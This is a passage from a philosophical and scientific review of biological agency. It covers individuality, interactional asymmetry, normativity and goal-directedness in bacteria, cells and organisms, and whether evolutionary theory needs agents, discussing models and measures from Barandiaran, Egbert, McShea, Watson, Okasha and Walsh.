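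Creatures with only one sensor had to rely more on memory, and a larger share of the causes of their movements was internal. This result comes from the 11 of 50 one-sensor populations that reached 80 per cent success. Creatures with two sensors and a harder task, distinguishing four sizes of block, showed no such increase in the internal share, although the chains of causes behind their movements lasted longer than in the easy task. The internal share and the length of the causal chains are both reasonable measures of being "caused from within", but they give different results for the same creatures. The internal share also rose when a creature lost a sensor, much as Babcock and McShea's measure of agency rises when a beetle cannot see the sky.

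The method is relevant to the diver because it can identify the causes of a single movement without a large sample. Juel and colleagues found that the same movement by one creature could have different causes at different moments. But the method requires the complete wiring of the network, which nobody has for a diver. The researchers also fixed the creature's borders in advance.

In *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit*, Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018) tried to find both the border between agent and environment and the asymmetry in their interaction. Integrated information measures how much the least disruptive cut through a system would change its behaviour. They modelled the agent and the environment as two infinitely large groups of on–off units. The agent's units affect one another with strength J_r, the environment's units do not affect one another, and the two groups affect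 each other with strength J_c. As J_r + J_c² falls towards the critical value of 2, integrated information grows without limit, both in the agent alone and in the agent and environment together. Near that point it is proportional to J_r for the agent and to J_c² for the pair. The agent is therefore more integrated than the pair when J_r is greater than J_c², which at the critical point means that J_c is below 1. With stronger coupling, the pair is more integrated, and the case for treating the agent as a separate source of activity weakens.

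Aguilera and Di Paolo also built an agent with two regions that inhibit each other, and tuned it to stay highly integrated at five coupling strengths between 0.8 and 1.2. It stayed highly integrated at all strengths from about −1.21 to 1.21. They connect this to the 2009 idea that an agent modulates its coupling to preserve itself. In the model, however, they vary the coupling themselves and the agent's own connections stay fixed after tuning, so the agent withstands changes in the coupling but does not make them.

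The free-energy principle also faces an objection about asymmetry. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues examined weakly coupled linear systems, the simplest to which the principle might apply. The principle's assumptions held only for a narrow range of parameters, in which perception and action were symmetrical in a way that would be very unusual for a living thing. *The Problem of Meaning* (2022) defends the principle by separating two kinds of system it can describe. The first kind, which includes pendulums and the Watt governors that regulate the speed of steam engines, cannot change their relation to their environment. The second kind choose actions by their expected consequences, as does the paper's simulated bacterium, which learned to climb a chemical gradient. The distinction is sensible, but it means that asymmetry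 is a feature of some models built with the principle and does not follow from the principle itself.

The most direct measure relies on intervention. LuValle and colleagues simulated rows of on–off cells that follow fixed rules, and designated one stretch of cells as the agent and the rest as its environment. They flipped a single cell and followed the effects for 32 steps, for 2,000 pairs of rules. Let X be the average share of the environment's cells that a flip inside the agent changes, out of those it could have reached, and Y the corresponding share for flips in the environment. The balance of influence is then:

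α = (X − Y) / (X + Y)

If flips inside the agent change 30 per cent of the reachable cells outside, and flips outside change 10 per cent of the reachable cells inside, α is 0.5. A negative value means that more influence runs inward. LuValle and colleagues rightly do not take that as evidence against agency, since a gliding bird is still an agent even though the air affects it more than it affects the air. They also tested how long a disturbance persists inside the agent. A low score on this test does not count against a system either, because a good regulator may erase disturbances on purpose.

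They also constructed pairs of controllers with identical information profiles and opposite results. A heater that turns on when a room is cold and one that turns on when it is hot carry the same information from sensor to switch, but only the first keeps the room comfortable. Modulation has the same limitation. A Parkinson's tremor comes from the person's own body and changes how their hand interacts with the environment, yet Barandiaran and colleagues do not count it as an action.

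## Normativity, or success and failure by the system's own standards

Barandiaran and colleagues' third condition for agency, normativity, requires that an agent's interactions can succeed or fail. On this account, the tremor is not an action because the movement does not respond to any norm of the person's own. A bacterium can fail to feed itself, even though its molecules obey physical laws as strictly as a planet does. A planet cannot fail to follow its orbit, and if astronomers find it off its predicted course, they have miscalculated or missed some other force.

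Machines and other artifacts can fail, but only by standards that people set. A cracked cup, for example, is broken if someone wants to drink tea from it but fine if they want to keep pens in it. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore require that an agent's norm, its standard of success and failure, come from the agent itself. For simple cases, they use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably.

### From running down to "ought"

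David Hume argued that no number of statements about how things are can establish how they ought to be. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, answer him by following Immanuel Kant, who looked for norms among the conditions that make a thing possible. A rock continues to exist without doing anything, whereas a cell's precarious processes run down unless the rest of the cell keeps them going. So at any moment there is something the cell must do to keep existing. Sugar is good for the cell and a toxin is bad for it, regardless of any observer.

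This argument supplies a standard, but it may not supply an "ought". A candle flame needs wax to keep burning, but few people would say that it ought to get some. Fulda adds, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, that a means is not related to its goal in the way a necessary cause is related to its effect. A bacterium can often reach food by several routes, so no particular route is necessary for its survival, but we can still ask whether the route it took was appropriate.

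Defenders can accept a conditional "ought" that applies only if the cell is to persist. This is much weaker than a moral obligation, but it is enough to distinguish the bacterium from the planet, though not from the flame.

### Detecting a drift toward breakdown

A system can have a standard without acting to meet it. For example, a cell might rebuild its membrane and catalysts as long as food arrives at a steady rate, but shrink and die without responding if the supply falls. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, therefore distinguished bare self-production from adaptivity. An adaptive system can detect, at least in some circumstances, whether it is moving towards or away from the limit of what it can survive, and it acts to slow or reverse a dangerous trend before it reaches that limit. This takes time, so there must be some delay between a disturbance and the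 damage it would do.

Barandiaran and Egbert found the definition hard to apply, because it does not specify how close to the limit a system must be or how to measure a trend. Many models also treated the limit as a fixed line, with death on the other side, which left no room for a failure from which a system could recover. They replaced the line with a simple model of metabolism, in which A is the concentration of the cell's catalysts and F is the concentration of food:

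dA/dt = −0.075A³ + 0.5FA² − A

The middle term is the rate at which catalysts turn food into more catalysts. The first term is the same reaction running backwards, and the last is the breakdown of catalysts. When F is 1.4, A settles at 7.57 if it starts above about 1.76. If it starts below that, it falls to zero and the cell dies. When F is below about 1.1, every cell eventually dies, however many catalysts it starts with.

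Barandiaran and Egbert's model of a cell has three regions. In the viable region, the cell will survive if nothing changes. In the precarious region, it will die unless the food supply improves. In the terminal region, it is still alive, but food cannot rise fast enough to save it. For each point in the precarious region, they calculated the smallest steady rise in food that would save the cell. They call the result a normative field, and count behaviour as norm-following if its effect on the food level correlates positively with that field.

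For example, a cell with A at 5 and F at 1.0 and a cell with A at 1.5 and F at 1.4 are both dying. According to the equation, the first would recover if F rose at once to 1.1, but the second would need F to rise to about 1.56, even though it already has more food around it. How much food is enough depends on the cell's state as well as its surroundings.

### Letting metabolism steer

In the standard picture of *E. coli*, receptors detect attractants directly, and metabolism builds the machinery for swimming but does not control the direction. Julius Adler supported this picture in 1969 by showing that the cells swim towards some chemicals they cannot metabolise and ignore others that they metabolise extensively. Later researchers found that metabolism influences movement in several species, probably including *E. coli*. In *Azospirillum brasilense*, blocking the metabolism of one attractant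 stops the cells from swimming towards that chemical but not towards others.

In *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo simulated cells with no receptors and no signalling pathway. Each cell had a catalyst that used food to make more of itself and broke down over time, and cells with more catalyst were more likely to tumble. A cell with a failing metabolism therefore wandered about, while a thriving one tumbled more or less on the spot. Unlike *E. coli*, the cells did not need to compare concentrations over time.

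They spread 100 cells evenly over a square 200 units wide and varied what was in it:

- With one patch of food, the cells gathered around the patch.
- With a second food spread evenly everywhere, at half the peak concentration of the first, the cells mostly stayed where they were and ignored the richer patch.
- With two patches and a chemical that blocked the use of one food, the cells left that patch but remained at the other.
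- With food everywhere and a patch of toxin, the cells moved away from the toxin, although they had no means of detecting it except its effect on their metabolism.
- With a food they could use only after picking up another substance elsewhere, the food attracted only the cells that had already found that substance.

In a final experiment, with 5,000 cells over 50 trials, two necessary resources increased in different directions and a toxin lay between them. The cells gathered where the combination of all three chemicals let their metabolism work, rather than where either resource was most concentrated.

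In these simulations, whether a chemical attracts or repels a cell depends on what it does to that cell's metabolism at the time. This comes close to what Barandiaran and colleagues mean by a norm of the system's own. But the model is a proof of concept and does not show that real bacteria steer this way. Its cells use no energy to move and never use up the food around them, and the researchers chose the parameters by hand to produce the desired behaviour. A similar mechanism in nature may involve fumarate, a product of ordinary metabolism that acts on the flagellar motor and makes the cell more likely to tumble.

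Being steered by metabolism is not always an advantage. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, compared four rules for adjusting the food level in a similar model, where a cell could also burst if it had too many metabolites. One rule kept food near a fixed level and ignored metabolism. Another raised food when metabolites were low and reduced it when they were high. Both were fatal for a starved cell in rich surroundings. The first reduced food to its usual target, which was too low for a starved cell. The second raised food so far that, once the metabolites had recovered, the cell could not reduce it quickly enough to avoid bursting.

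A third rule responded to whether metabolites were rising or falling. It saved more cells, but left some balanced close to death. The most successful rule responded to that trend when metabolites were scarce and to the food level when they were plentiful. A cell can therefore respond reliably to its internal state and still fail by its own standard.

### Norms from selection history

The main rival account takes norms from evolution. On Ruth Millikan's view, a trait's proper function is what natural selection favoured it for. A heart that cannot pump is defective because ancestral hearts were selected for pumping, whatever this heart now does for its owner. Barandiaran and Egbert reverse the order of explanation, holding that selection favoured a trait because it already served the organism's self-maintenance.

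The two accounts often agree, because what kept ancestors alive usually keeps their descendants alive too. They can disagree when a mutation changes a bacterium's steering so that it avoids an industrial toxin none of its ancestors met. On the organisational account, the steering works well because it keeps the cell alive. On the selection account, it may count as broken because it no longer works in the way that selection favoured.

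A defender of the selection account could reply that selection favoured a general ability to avoid harm, and that the new behaviour is an instance of it. This reply does not cover a bacterium built from scratch in a laboratory, which has no ancestors. On the organisational account, such a bacterium has norms as soon as it maintains itself.

The selection account handles reproduction better than the organisational account does. A salmon that dies after spawning has done what selection shaped it to do, but it has not preserved itself. Selection also explains things that self-maintenance cannot, such as why a species has one kind of sensor and not another. The organisational account seems better for deciding whether something is an agent now, because a system's present ability to act should not depend on its ancestry.

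### The 2009 definition and its verdicts

Barandiaran and colleagues combine the three conditions in a definition that applies to a system only with respect to a particular coupling, meaning a particular way of interacting with its environment. A system S is an agent for a coupling C with an environment E if and only if:

1. S is an open autonomous system in E.
   - It is a network of precarious, interdependent processes, as the individuality condition requires.
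   - E consists of the outside processes that affect S and that S affects.
   - S depends on certain conditions, which its own organisation specifies and which depend in turn on E.
2. S modulates C adaptively.
   - Modulating C means altering the constraints that determine it, in a way that depends on S.
   - The alteration is adaptive if it helps to maintain some of the processes that make up S.

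The first part provides individuality and the source of the norms, and the second provides interactional asymmetry and ties it to those norms. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the three conditions to five cases:

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction serve its own norms? | Is it an agent here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
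| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the flow benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These judgments apply to particular interactions rather than to whole creatures. The kitten is not the agent when its mother moves it closer to her, but it may be one when it crawls towards her. A cell may be an agent when it swims but not during osmosis, where water or dissolved substances cross its membrane without the cell controlling the flow. The person with the tremor is an agent in other respects.

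The definition has trouble accounting for failed actions, because its second part counts an alteration as adaptive only if it helps to maintain the system. On a strict reading, a bacterium that follows a sugar gradient into a poison is not acting at all, rather than acting badly. An account of norms needs to allow for actions that go wrong. Barandiaran and Egbert's later criterion does so, because behaviour can correlate with the normative field overall and still include mistakes.

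The table specifies chemotaxis that depends on metabolism, but the definition also seems to admit a bacterium steered by receptors alone, since it usually finds food. Barandiaran and colleagues say in a note that regulation must come from the system as a whole, not from a part that follows a fixed norm regardless of the state of the rest. They leave open how to classify a reflex that works independently but is still useful. If the stricter reading is right and such reflexes don't count, the standard picture of *E. coli* falls short of agency, and the bacterium, the most common example in this literature, qualifies only to the extent that its metabolism helps steer it.

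### Norms beyond survival

People follow many norms that have little to do with staying alive, and some that put their lives at risk. Even in simpler cases, a goal can matter without being necessary for survival. Fulda gives the example of an animal that tries to eat an insect but will not die if the insect escapes.

Barandiaran and colleagues reply that habits, like bodies, sustain themselves and so can have norms of their own. Failing to perform a habit can be bad for the habit without harming the person. They also say that individuals take on social norms from others, and that succeeding or failing by those norms affects an identity that is partly social.

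The reply works better for habits than for culture. Barandiaran and Egbert trace the rule against lying to the fact that communication would be impossible if everyone lied all the time. But one liar does not end communication, and may benefit from the lie. The norm therefore seems to depend on the survival of a shared practice, and a further argument is needed to show that it is the individual's own. Habits also raise the question of whose norm counts, because when a smoker quits, the habit fails by its own standard but the body benefits.

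Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo, in *The only wrong cell is the dead one*, take the social point further and deny that a lone cell has norms at all. They use Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who has learned to add two but goes from 1,000 to 1,004 and insists that this follows the same rule as before. If the pupil's own interpretation decided what the rule required, anything the pupil did would be correct. They conclude that following a norm requires a difference between being right and seeming right to oneself, and that only correction by other people can establish this difference. On their view, when a cell dies, its behaviour was not enough to keep it alive, but it was not incorrect.

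They accept that a cell can be goal-directed and can succeed or fail, which is all that normativity means in the 2009 definition, so the dispute is partly about the word "norm". But they also claim that we cannot tell a cell's own failure from the effect of a hostile environment, and Egbert's model counts against this. Some of its cells changed the food level in the right direction but too slowly to survive, and others changed it in the wrong direction when the opposite change would have saved them. We can tell these deaths apart without a community to correct the cells. The argument does show that a bacterium's norms are not rules it could understand or misunderstand, so those norms cannot by themselves explain what the pupil is learning.

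### Yes or no, and more or less

Barandiaran and colleagues say that normativity can be stronger or weaker, yet their definition gives a yes-or-no answer. Fulda objects that an account based on self-maintenance makes normativity all or nothing, because a system that fails by its standard ceases to exist. Most failures don't end the system. An animal that regulates its temperature poorly, for example, may live for years in worse condition than it otherwise would.

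The normative field partly answers this. A cell can enter the precarious region and recover, and the increase in food it needs to recover measures how badly it is doing. This fits the 2009 remark about degrees of improvement and adequacy. A system either has its own norms or does not, but one that has them can meet them to varying degrees. However, the model measures distance from death, so it still does not account for an animal that functions poorly but is in no danger of dying.

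How well a system meets its own norms does not show how much of an agent it is. A starving person is further from meeting their norms than a well-fed bacterium, but is not less of an agent. Adaptivity is a better candidate for comparing agents, since systems differ in how many threats they can detect and correct. Egbert's comparison suggests one way to measure it, by counting the starting conditions from which a cell can survive. The result depends on which conditions one includes, and Egbert notes that the ranking of the two simplest rules might change in a different model.

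## Goal-directedness in organisms and how it can be measured

Goal-directedness is the tendency to reach or hold a particular state despite disturbances and from different starting points. Barandiaran and colleagues use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably for simple cases, but goal-directedness needs its own account because a system can have a norm without pursuing it, or pursue a goal that doesn't serve a norm of its own. A cell that rebuilds itself but cannot respond to a falling food supply has a norm and does nothing to pursue it. A homing torpedo follows a ship through every change of course, but reaching the ship destroys the torpedo, so its behavior does not serve its own maintenance.

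### From feedback to teleonomy

In 1943, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed that negative feedback governs all goal-directed behaviour. Signals from the goal show how far off the system is, and the system acts to reduce the error. Their idea became central to cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. It explained how something could aim at a future state without the future causing the present. But feedback from the goal cannot explain all goal-directed behaviour, because people have searched for the Holy Grail, which sends no signals, and a salmon may head for a home stream that has dried up.

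Biologists were also wary of teleology, or explanation by purposes, because it had become associated with a divine designer, vital forces and the belief that evolution itself is heading somewhere. As Dresow and Love (2023) recount in *Teleonomy*, Colin Pittendrigh coined the word "teleonomy" in 1958, and prominent biologists adopted it as a name for the kind of purposiveness that science could accept. Ernst Mayr applied it to processes guided to an endpoint by an evolved programme, chiefly a genetic one. The programme exists before the process begins, so the endpoint does not have to act backwards in time.

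The word later fell out of favour, and Dresow and Love doubt that it has much to offer current research. Okasha (2022) points out in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that Mayr's version has a weakness, because genes respond so much to their surroundings that the genome is a poor match for a stored set of instructions.

Organisational accounts instead hold that goals come from the organism as a whole. López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that a living thing's most basic goal is to remain viable, and that this goal comes from its own organisation, whereas a designer sets a machine's goal in advance. This distinction helps decide whether a goal belongs to the system or its designer, but not how strongly or how well the system pursues it.

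### Persistence and plasticity

Two behavioural marks that Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel made prominent, persistence and plasticity, are useful for measuring goal-directedness. Persistence is returning to a course after a disturbance, as when a student stops to greet a friend on the way to a lecture and then walks on. Plasticity is reaching the same end from different starting points. The student shows it if they can find the lecture hall from the dining hall as well as from home.

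Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turned both marks into numbers. They define persistence as:

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

N is the number of moves a system makes, G is the number that take it closer to the goal, and R is the share of moves that would do so by chance. In open space R is 0.5, so a system that moves at random scores 0 and one that always moves closer to the goal scores 1. Near the edge of a dish a bacterium has fewer ways to move outwards, so R is higher there.

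To measure plasticity, Lee and McShea plot the length of each path against its starting distance and divide 1 by the slope. Plasticity is 1 if each extra centimetre of starting distance adds one centimetre to the path, and 0.25 if it adds four.

Suppose we test a ball in a felt-lined bowl, a room whose thermostat controls a heater and a cooler, and a bacterium in a dish with sugar in the middle. We disturb each one 100 times, ten times from each of ten starting points, and record 1,000 small movements. With invented numbers, and R at 0.5, the results might be:

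| System | End state | Times reached, out of 100 | Different routes | Movements towards it, out of 1,000 | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Bottom of the bowl | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| Room | 20°C | 90 | 9 | 900 | 0.8 |
| Bacterium | Sugar | 80 | 80 | 600 | 0.2 |

The ball always rolls down the same way from the same place. The room never recovers from the coldest start, because the heater is too weak. The bacterium tumbles at random, so it never takes the same path twice, and it sometimes wanders off.

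The ball scores best on success and persistence, although it is the one most people would hesitate to call goal-directed. The bacterium scores best on the number of routes, but that is a poor measure of goal-directedness, since shaking the bowl would send the ball down a different route every time.

The ball's persistence also depends on how we treat gravity. Lee and McShea use R to remove the effect of everything except the goal and whatever guides the system to it. If gravity guides the ball, R is 0.5 and the ball scores 1. If gravity is merely a constraint, like the edge of a dish, any ball would have to roll down, so R is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. We therefore have to decide whether gravity guides the ball or merely constrains it before we can score the ball, even though we wanted to use the score to decide this.

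Lee and McShea measured persistence and plasticity in real *E. coli* swimming in a channel with a gradient of an attractant. Persistence was about 0.04 along most of the channel, so about 52 in every 100 half-second movements went towards the attractant. Plasticity was 0.71 or 0.50, depending on where they drew the finishing line. They also asked a person to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate, 40 times, by moving one finger along a grid. The person's persistence was between 0.08 and 0.47 at most distances from the source, and higher close to it, where the heat was detectable. The person's plasticity was only 0.18.

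Lee and McShea warn against ranking the person and the bacterium because their tasks were too different. They conclude from the results that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that persistence and plasticity are partly independent. The evidence for independence is weaker, because the bacteria's plasticity scores include only cells that reached the line while the camera was following them. Lee and McShea expect little bias from this, but a cell swimming at random might also score well if only its successful trips counted.

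*E. coli* cannot metabolise the attractant used in this experiment. The cells gained no food by pursuing it, but this did not lower the scores.

### The ball in the bowl

Nagel tried to exclude the ball by adding a condition called orthogonality, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure. One way to understand it is that we could disconnect a thermostat from its heater and leave both in working order, but we could not separate the ball's displacement from the force that brings it back. Francis Heylighen proposes that a system is goal-directed if it is far from equilibrium, as living things are, and disturbances fail to push it out of range of a stable state. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) points out that requiring a system to be far from equilibrium also excludes the moving patterns in Lenia, a smoother relative of the Game of Life. These patterns meet many of the classic criteria, but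 the program has no explicit energy. The requirement also seems to admit a candle flame, which recovers its shape after a draught.

These difficulties may have a general reason. To call a system goal-directed is partly to say what it would do if disturbed, and Tugby, in *The property of goal-directedness*, finds it hard to spell this out without running into counterexamples, circularity or triviality.

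Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock accept the ball as goal-directed, but only minimally. On their field account, a thing that strays can get back on course only if guidance is available wherever it goes, so the guidance must come from a larger structure, or field, around it. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) compare two watches. An old mechanical watch that runs slow stays slow, while a watch in radio contact with a phone corrects itself. The field must be outside the thing it guides, but it can be inside the organism. In a fruit fly embryo, for example, chemical gradients that span the body guide the cells.

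On this account, researchers can start by looking for the field, but they may find fields too easily. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, treat the mosquitoes of the Alaskan Arctic as a field that guides caribou, because the herds drift towards places with fewer insects. They reply that "field" is no more permissive than "mechanism", a word scientists use without complaint. That is fair, but if fields are everywhere, finding one is weak evidence that a system has goals, and researchers have to rely mostly on differences of degree.

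McShea and Babcock base those degrees on the same nesting of fields that they use to grade agency. The ball ranks below the bacterium because it has no inner levels, although it came first for persistence in the invented table. Lee and McShea's scores describe performance, and a simple thing can perform perfectly when its task is easy, whereas nesting describes the machinery behind the performance.

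### Accepting strain now for a better state later

A ball rolling down the side of a bowl may stop in a dent partway down, because every way out begins uphill. In *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, Watson (2023) bases a measure of agency on the ability to get past such obstacles. Psychologists call the human version delayed gratification, as when a child leaves one marshmallow uneaten to get two later.

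Watson applies the idea to wholes whose parts interfere with one another. Suppose the total strain among a group of cells is 4 in their present arrangement, at least 6 in any arrangement one step away, and 1 in an arrangement further off. If the cells only make changes that immediately reduce strain, they stay at 4. If the way they are connected takes them through a higher-strain arrangement to the one with a strain of 1, they end up under less strain than they would have without that organisation. Watson holds that the whole is, to that extent, more agential than its parts.

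The detour must reflect information about the particular obstacles, so Watson does not count random jolts, such as shaking that knocks a ball out of a dent. By this standard, a bacterium that strays down a sugar gradient and comes across a richer patch has found it only by luck. A ball with momentum scores slightly above zero in some landscapes, because its speed reflects the slope it has already rolled down and may carry it over a small bump to somewhere lower.

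Watson also describes how a system could acquire this ability without a designer. In simulations, a network of simple units settles into a state that satisfies many of the constraints between them, though often not as many as possible. Occasional shocks scramble the units, and they settle again. Meanwhile, the network slowly strengthens the connections that match the states it visits, which makes frequently visited states easier to reach. Better states tend to be reachable from more starting points, so the network comes to reach them more often, sometimes by passing through worse states. It can even become more likely to reach good states it has never visited.

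The measure depends on what we take the parts' goals to be. Watson suggests that if cells aim to survive and reproduce, a human body serves them well, since single cells do not normally form colonies of tens of trillions that live for decades on dry land. But many cells in a body stop dividing or die for the benefit of the rest, while cells in a tumour divide freely. Watson could reply that the tumour's success is short-lived, because its cells die with the patient. That answer is reasonable, but it requires adding up the interests of all the cells over a long period. An observer who cared about the worst-off cell would get a different result.

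### Which parts of life are candidates

Watson compares a whole with its parts but lets the observer choose the parts. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, propose a thought experiment that helps with this choice. They imagine removing an entity and putting it back at random somewhere in its normal environment. If it can keep itself going for a time and reproduce, it is a candidate for goal-directedness. If it can do so only in a particular position within something larger, any goal more plausibly belongs to the larger thing.

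Here is how they apply it:

- A human gene fails, because a cell would generally not copy it if it were somewhere else in the nucleus.
- A chromosome can pass if its environment is the nucleus, but not if it is the whole cell.
- Many cells pass, although highly specialised ones, such as long motor neurons, do not.
- Tissues and organs mostly fail. A skin graft, for example, dies without a blood supply.
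- Most organisms pass, because they can survive and reproduce after a move without having to fit into a particular position.
- Many insect colonies pass too, and beekeepers routinely move whole hives.

Organoids, small organ-like structures grown from stem cells, look like a counterexample because they survive outside the body. Bourrat and Barron reply that an organoid would die if placed just anywhere in the laboratory. They concede that the choice of environment is partly arbitrary.

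The test can give a different result from the behavioural measures. Nagel's example of a goal-directed process is the body keeping the water content of the blood near 90 per cent. The kidneys help to do this and would presumably score well on persistence, but a kidney fails the test because it works only when properly connected to the rest of the body. The test is better understood as a way of deciding which entity a goal belongs to than as a measure of goal-directedness.

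For Bourrat and Barron, whether to explain something by a goal is a separate question from whether it passes their test. The heart fails the test, but "the heart is for pumping blood" is often enough of an explanation, while a step-by-step account of blood flow, muscle contraction and nerves would fill a book. They call such goal-based explanations teleonomic, reviving Pittendrigh's word. These explanations also suggest hypotheses, because a structure that is for something should have features that researchers can look for.

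Describing living things as if they had purposes can leave out things that matter. The heart's purpose makes sense only inside a body, and people may forget that "as if" was only a manner of speaking. Biologists once thought that worker bees existed to serve the queen, which obscured how much the workers collectively control her. In the 1960s, claims that animals behave for the good of their species similarly obscured what happens to individuals.

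### What the observer has to supply

| Measure | Does it come in degrees? | What an observer must assume or decide |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Yes | Where the goal is, and which influences are guidance and which are constraints |
| Plasticity | Yes | Where the goal is, and that the system does not change between trials |
| Nested fields | Yes | What counts as a field, and where one level ends and the next begins |
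| Watson's comparison | Yes, relative to the parts | What the parts are and what each is trying to do |
| Bourrat and Barron's test | Not formally, though some candidates are better than others | What the entity's normal environment is |

Choosing the goal is the hardest of these decisions. Okasha argues that many different goals can fit the same behaviour, and that people tend to see purposes where there are none. Okasha thinks that unless goal-directed systems share some internal feature, most plausibly a representation of the goal, we should accept that we project goals onto them. It is debatable whether a bacterium has such a representation.

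Experiments can help identify an organism's goal. The philosopher Larry Wright discussed freshwater plankton that change their depth over the day as the light changes. Watching them in a lake will not show whether they are tracking light, oxygen or predators, because all of these can vary together. Artificial lamps let experimenters vary the light independently, and Wright concluded that the plankton's goal is to keep the light around them fairly constant, whatever advantage this brings.

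Experiments are less useful for identifying a goal when one result leads to another. A cheetah chases prey in order to eat, and eats in order to survive and breed, so any of these could be its goal. Bourrat and Barron avoid the problem by considering only survival and reproduction. Others try to measure the size of a system's goals, meaning how far ahead they reach, rather than how reliably the system pursues them.

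## Whether evolutionary biology should treat organisms as agents

Besides Bourrat and Barron's two questions, whether something has a goal and whether it helps to explain it by one, evolutionary biology raises a third: whether goals make any difference to the theory of evolution. Authors who call organisms agents may be making any of three claims:

- Biologists can usefully model organisms as if they were trying to maximise something, usually their genetic contribution to later generations.
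- Organisms really have goals, whether or not anyone finds it useful to describe them that way.
- Agency explains some evolutionary change that genes, development and natural selection leave unexplained.

A biologist can accept the modelling claim and reject the others. A biologist can also think that organisms have real goals, because natural selection gave them some, without thinking that evolutionary theory needs the concept of agency.

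### Modelling organisms as maximisers

The parasitic wasp *Nasonia* shows how the modelling works. Females lay their eggs in fly pupae. Their sons cannot fly and mate with females that emerge nearby, and the daughters then leave. A mother controls the sex of each egg, because fertilised eggs become daughters and unfertilised eggs become sons. In 1967 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out what share of sons would serve such a mother best, given what her neighbours lay. Let s be her share of sons, and let D and M be the total numbers of daughters and sons that emerge at the site. In the simplest version of the model, her return per egg is:

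W = (1 − s) + s × D/M

Here 1 − s represents her daughters, and s × D/M represents the mates her sons can expect. If two wasps lay equal numbers of eggs at a site and each lays 25 per cent sons, neither can do better by changing her share. With n wasps the stable share is (n − 1)/2n, which approaches 50 per cent as n grows. A lone wasp needs only enough sons to fertilise her daughters. Real *Nasonia* females lay mostly daughters when alone and a larger share of sons when others lay nearby. If they had laid the same share of sons regardless of their neighbours, biologists would have had to give up the model or change what they thought the wasp was maximising.

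*Agents and Goals in Evolution* (Okasha 2018) distinguishes two types of agential thinking. In type 1, the biologist treats something that has evolved, usually an organism, as an agent whose goal is its own fitness, but need not suppose that it calculates its fitness. In type 2, the agent is natural selection itself, pictured as Mother Nature choosing the best designs. Okasha defends type 1, within limits, and finds type 2 much harder to justify. *Concepts of agency in biology* (Okasha 2023) notes that talk of as-if agency does not usually extend to the evolutionary process.

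The wasps show how the idea of Mother Nature can mislead. If both wasps laid 5 per cent sons, each would score 1.9. But a wasp that switched to 25 per cent would score about 2.2 and lower her neighbour's score to about 1.2. Selection therefore favours more sons until both wasps lay 25 per cent and score only 1.5. Each wasp behaves as if she were choosing well for herself, but anyone choosing for the pair would have kept both at 5 per cent.

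Treating an organism as an agent also requires what Okasha calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits must serve a common goal. The reviewer of Okasha's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews compares this with explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires, which we can do only if their minds have some unity. Organisms usually meet the condition because most of their genes reach the next generation by the same route, so what helps one gene helps the rest.

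Conflict among genes can break this unity. Some male *Nasonia* carry an extra chromosome called PSR. Once the male's sperm has fertilised an egg, PSR destroys the other chromosomes that came from the father, so an egg that would have become a daughter develops into a son that carries PSR. The father's other genes can reach the next generation only through daughters. They would do best if he had as many daughters as possible, while PSR would do best if he had none, so there is no single goal to attribute to the wasp.

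Biologists often deal with such cases by treating the gene as the agent, a practice Okasha discusses in *Does a porpoise have a purpose?*, an interview on the Big Biology podcast. The models remain useful, but their success becomes weaker evidence of real goals, because a gene fails Bourrat and Barron's test and hardly anyone thinks that PSR is really trying to do anything.

Gardner (2019), responding to Okasha, gives a practical reason to treat organisms as agents. Most people fail to solve some logical problems until they see them restated as problems about agents with goals. Thinking about agents should therefore help biologists notice patterns and derive predictions that they would miss if they only tracked gene frequencies.

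### Walsh's claim that the goals are real

Denis Walsh, a philosopher of biology, defends a much stronger view in *Organisms, Agency, and Evolution* (2015). As *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* (Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé, 2024) explains, Walsh's book distinguishes object theories from agent theories. In an object theory, such as Newton's mechanics, the laws and forces that govern things exist independently of them. In an agent theory, agents respond to their conditions by changing their own state, which also changes those conditions. Walsh thinks organisms need an agent theory because they partly create the conditions they respond to.

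Fulda sets out the three ideas Walsh uses to describe those responses. An organism has a goal, a repertoire of things it could do, and affordances, which are features of its situation that help or hinder it. Glucose, for example, is an affordance for a bacterium that can feed on it. When a bacterium swims up a glucose gradient, a mechanical account describes how its parts produce the movement. Walsh adds that the bacterium would have used another response that led to the glucose if that mechanism had failed or conditions had been different, because it needs glucose.

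A full mechanical account would cover that addition too, because what a cell would do if a pathway failed is a fact about its machinery. The addition is also sometimes false. *E. coli* mutants that lack a key part of the signalling system still swim, but they can no longer find their way up a gradient.

Walsh connects agency to evolution through development. A growing organism adjusts to its genes and surroundings in ways that often keep it in working order, so the variation that selection acts on is already biased towards forms that work. On this view, organisms contribute to adaptation through what they do as they grow. Andrew Buskell and Adrian Currie, reviewing Walsh's book in *Forces, friction and fractionation*, find the view attractive, consistent with existing research and a useful corrective to the idea that biology is only about genes. But even if the theory fits existing research,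 it still has to yield a prediction that other theories do not.

### Dry parents and deep roots

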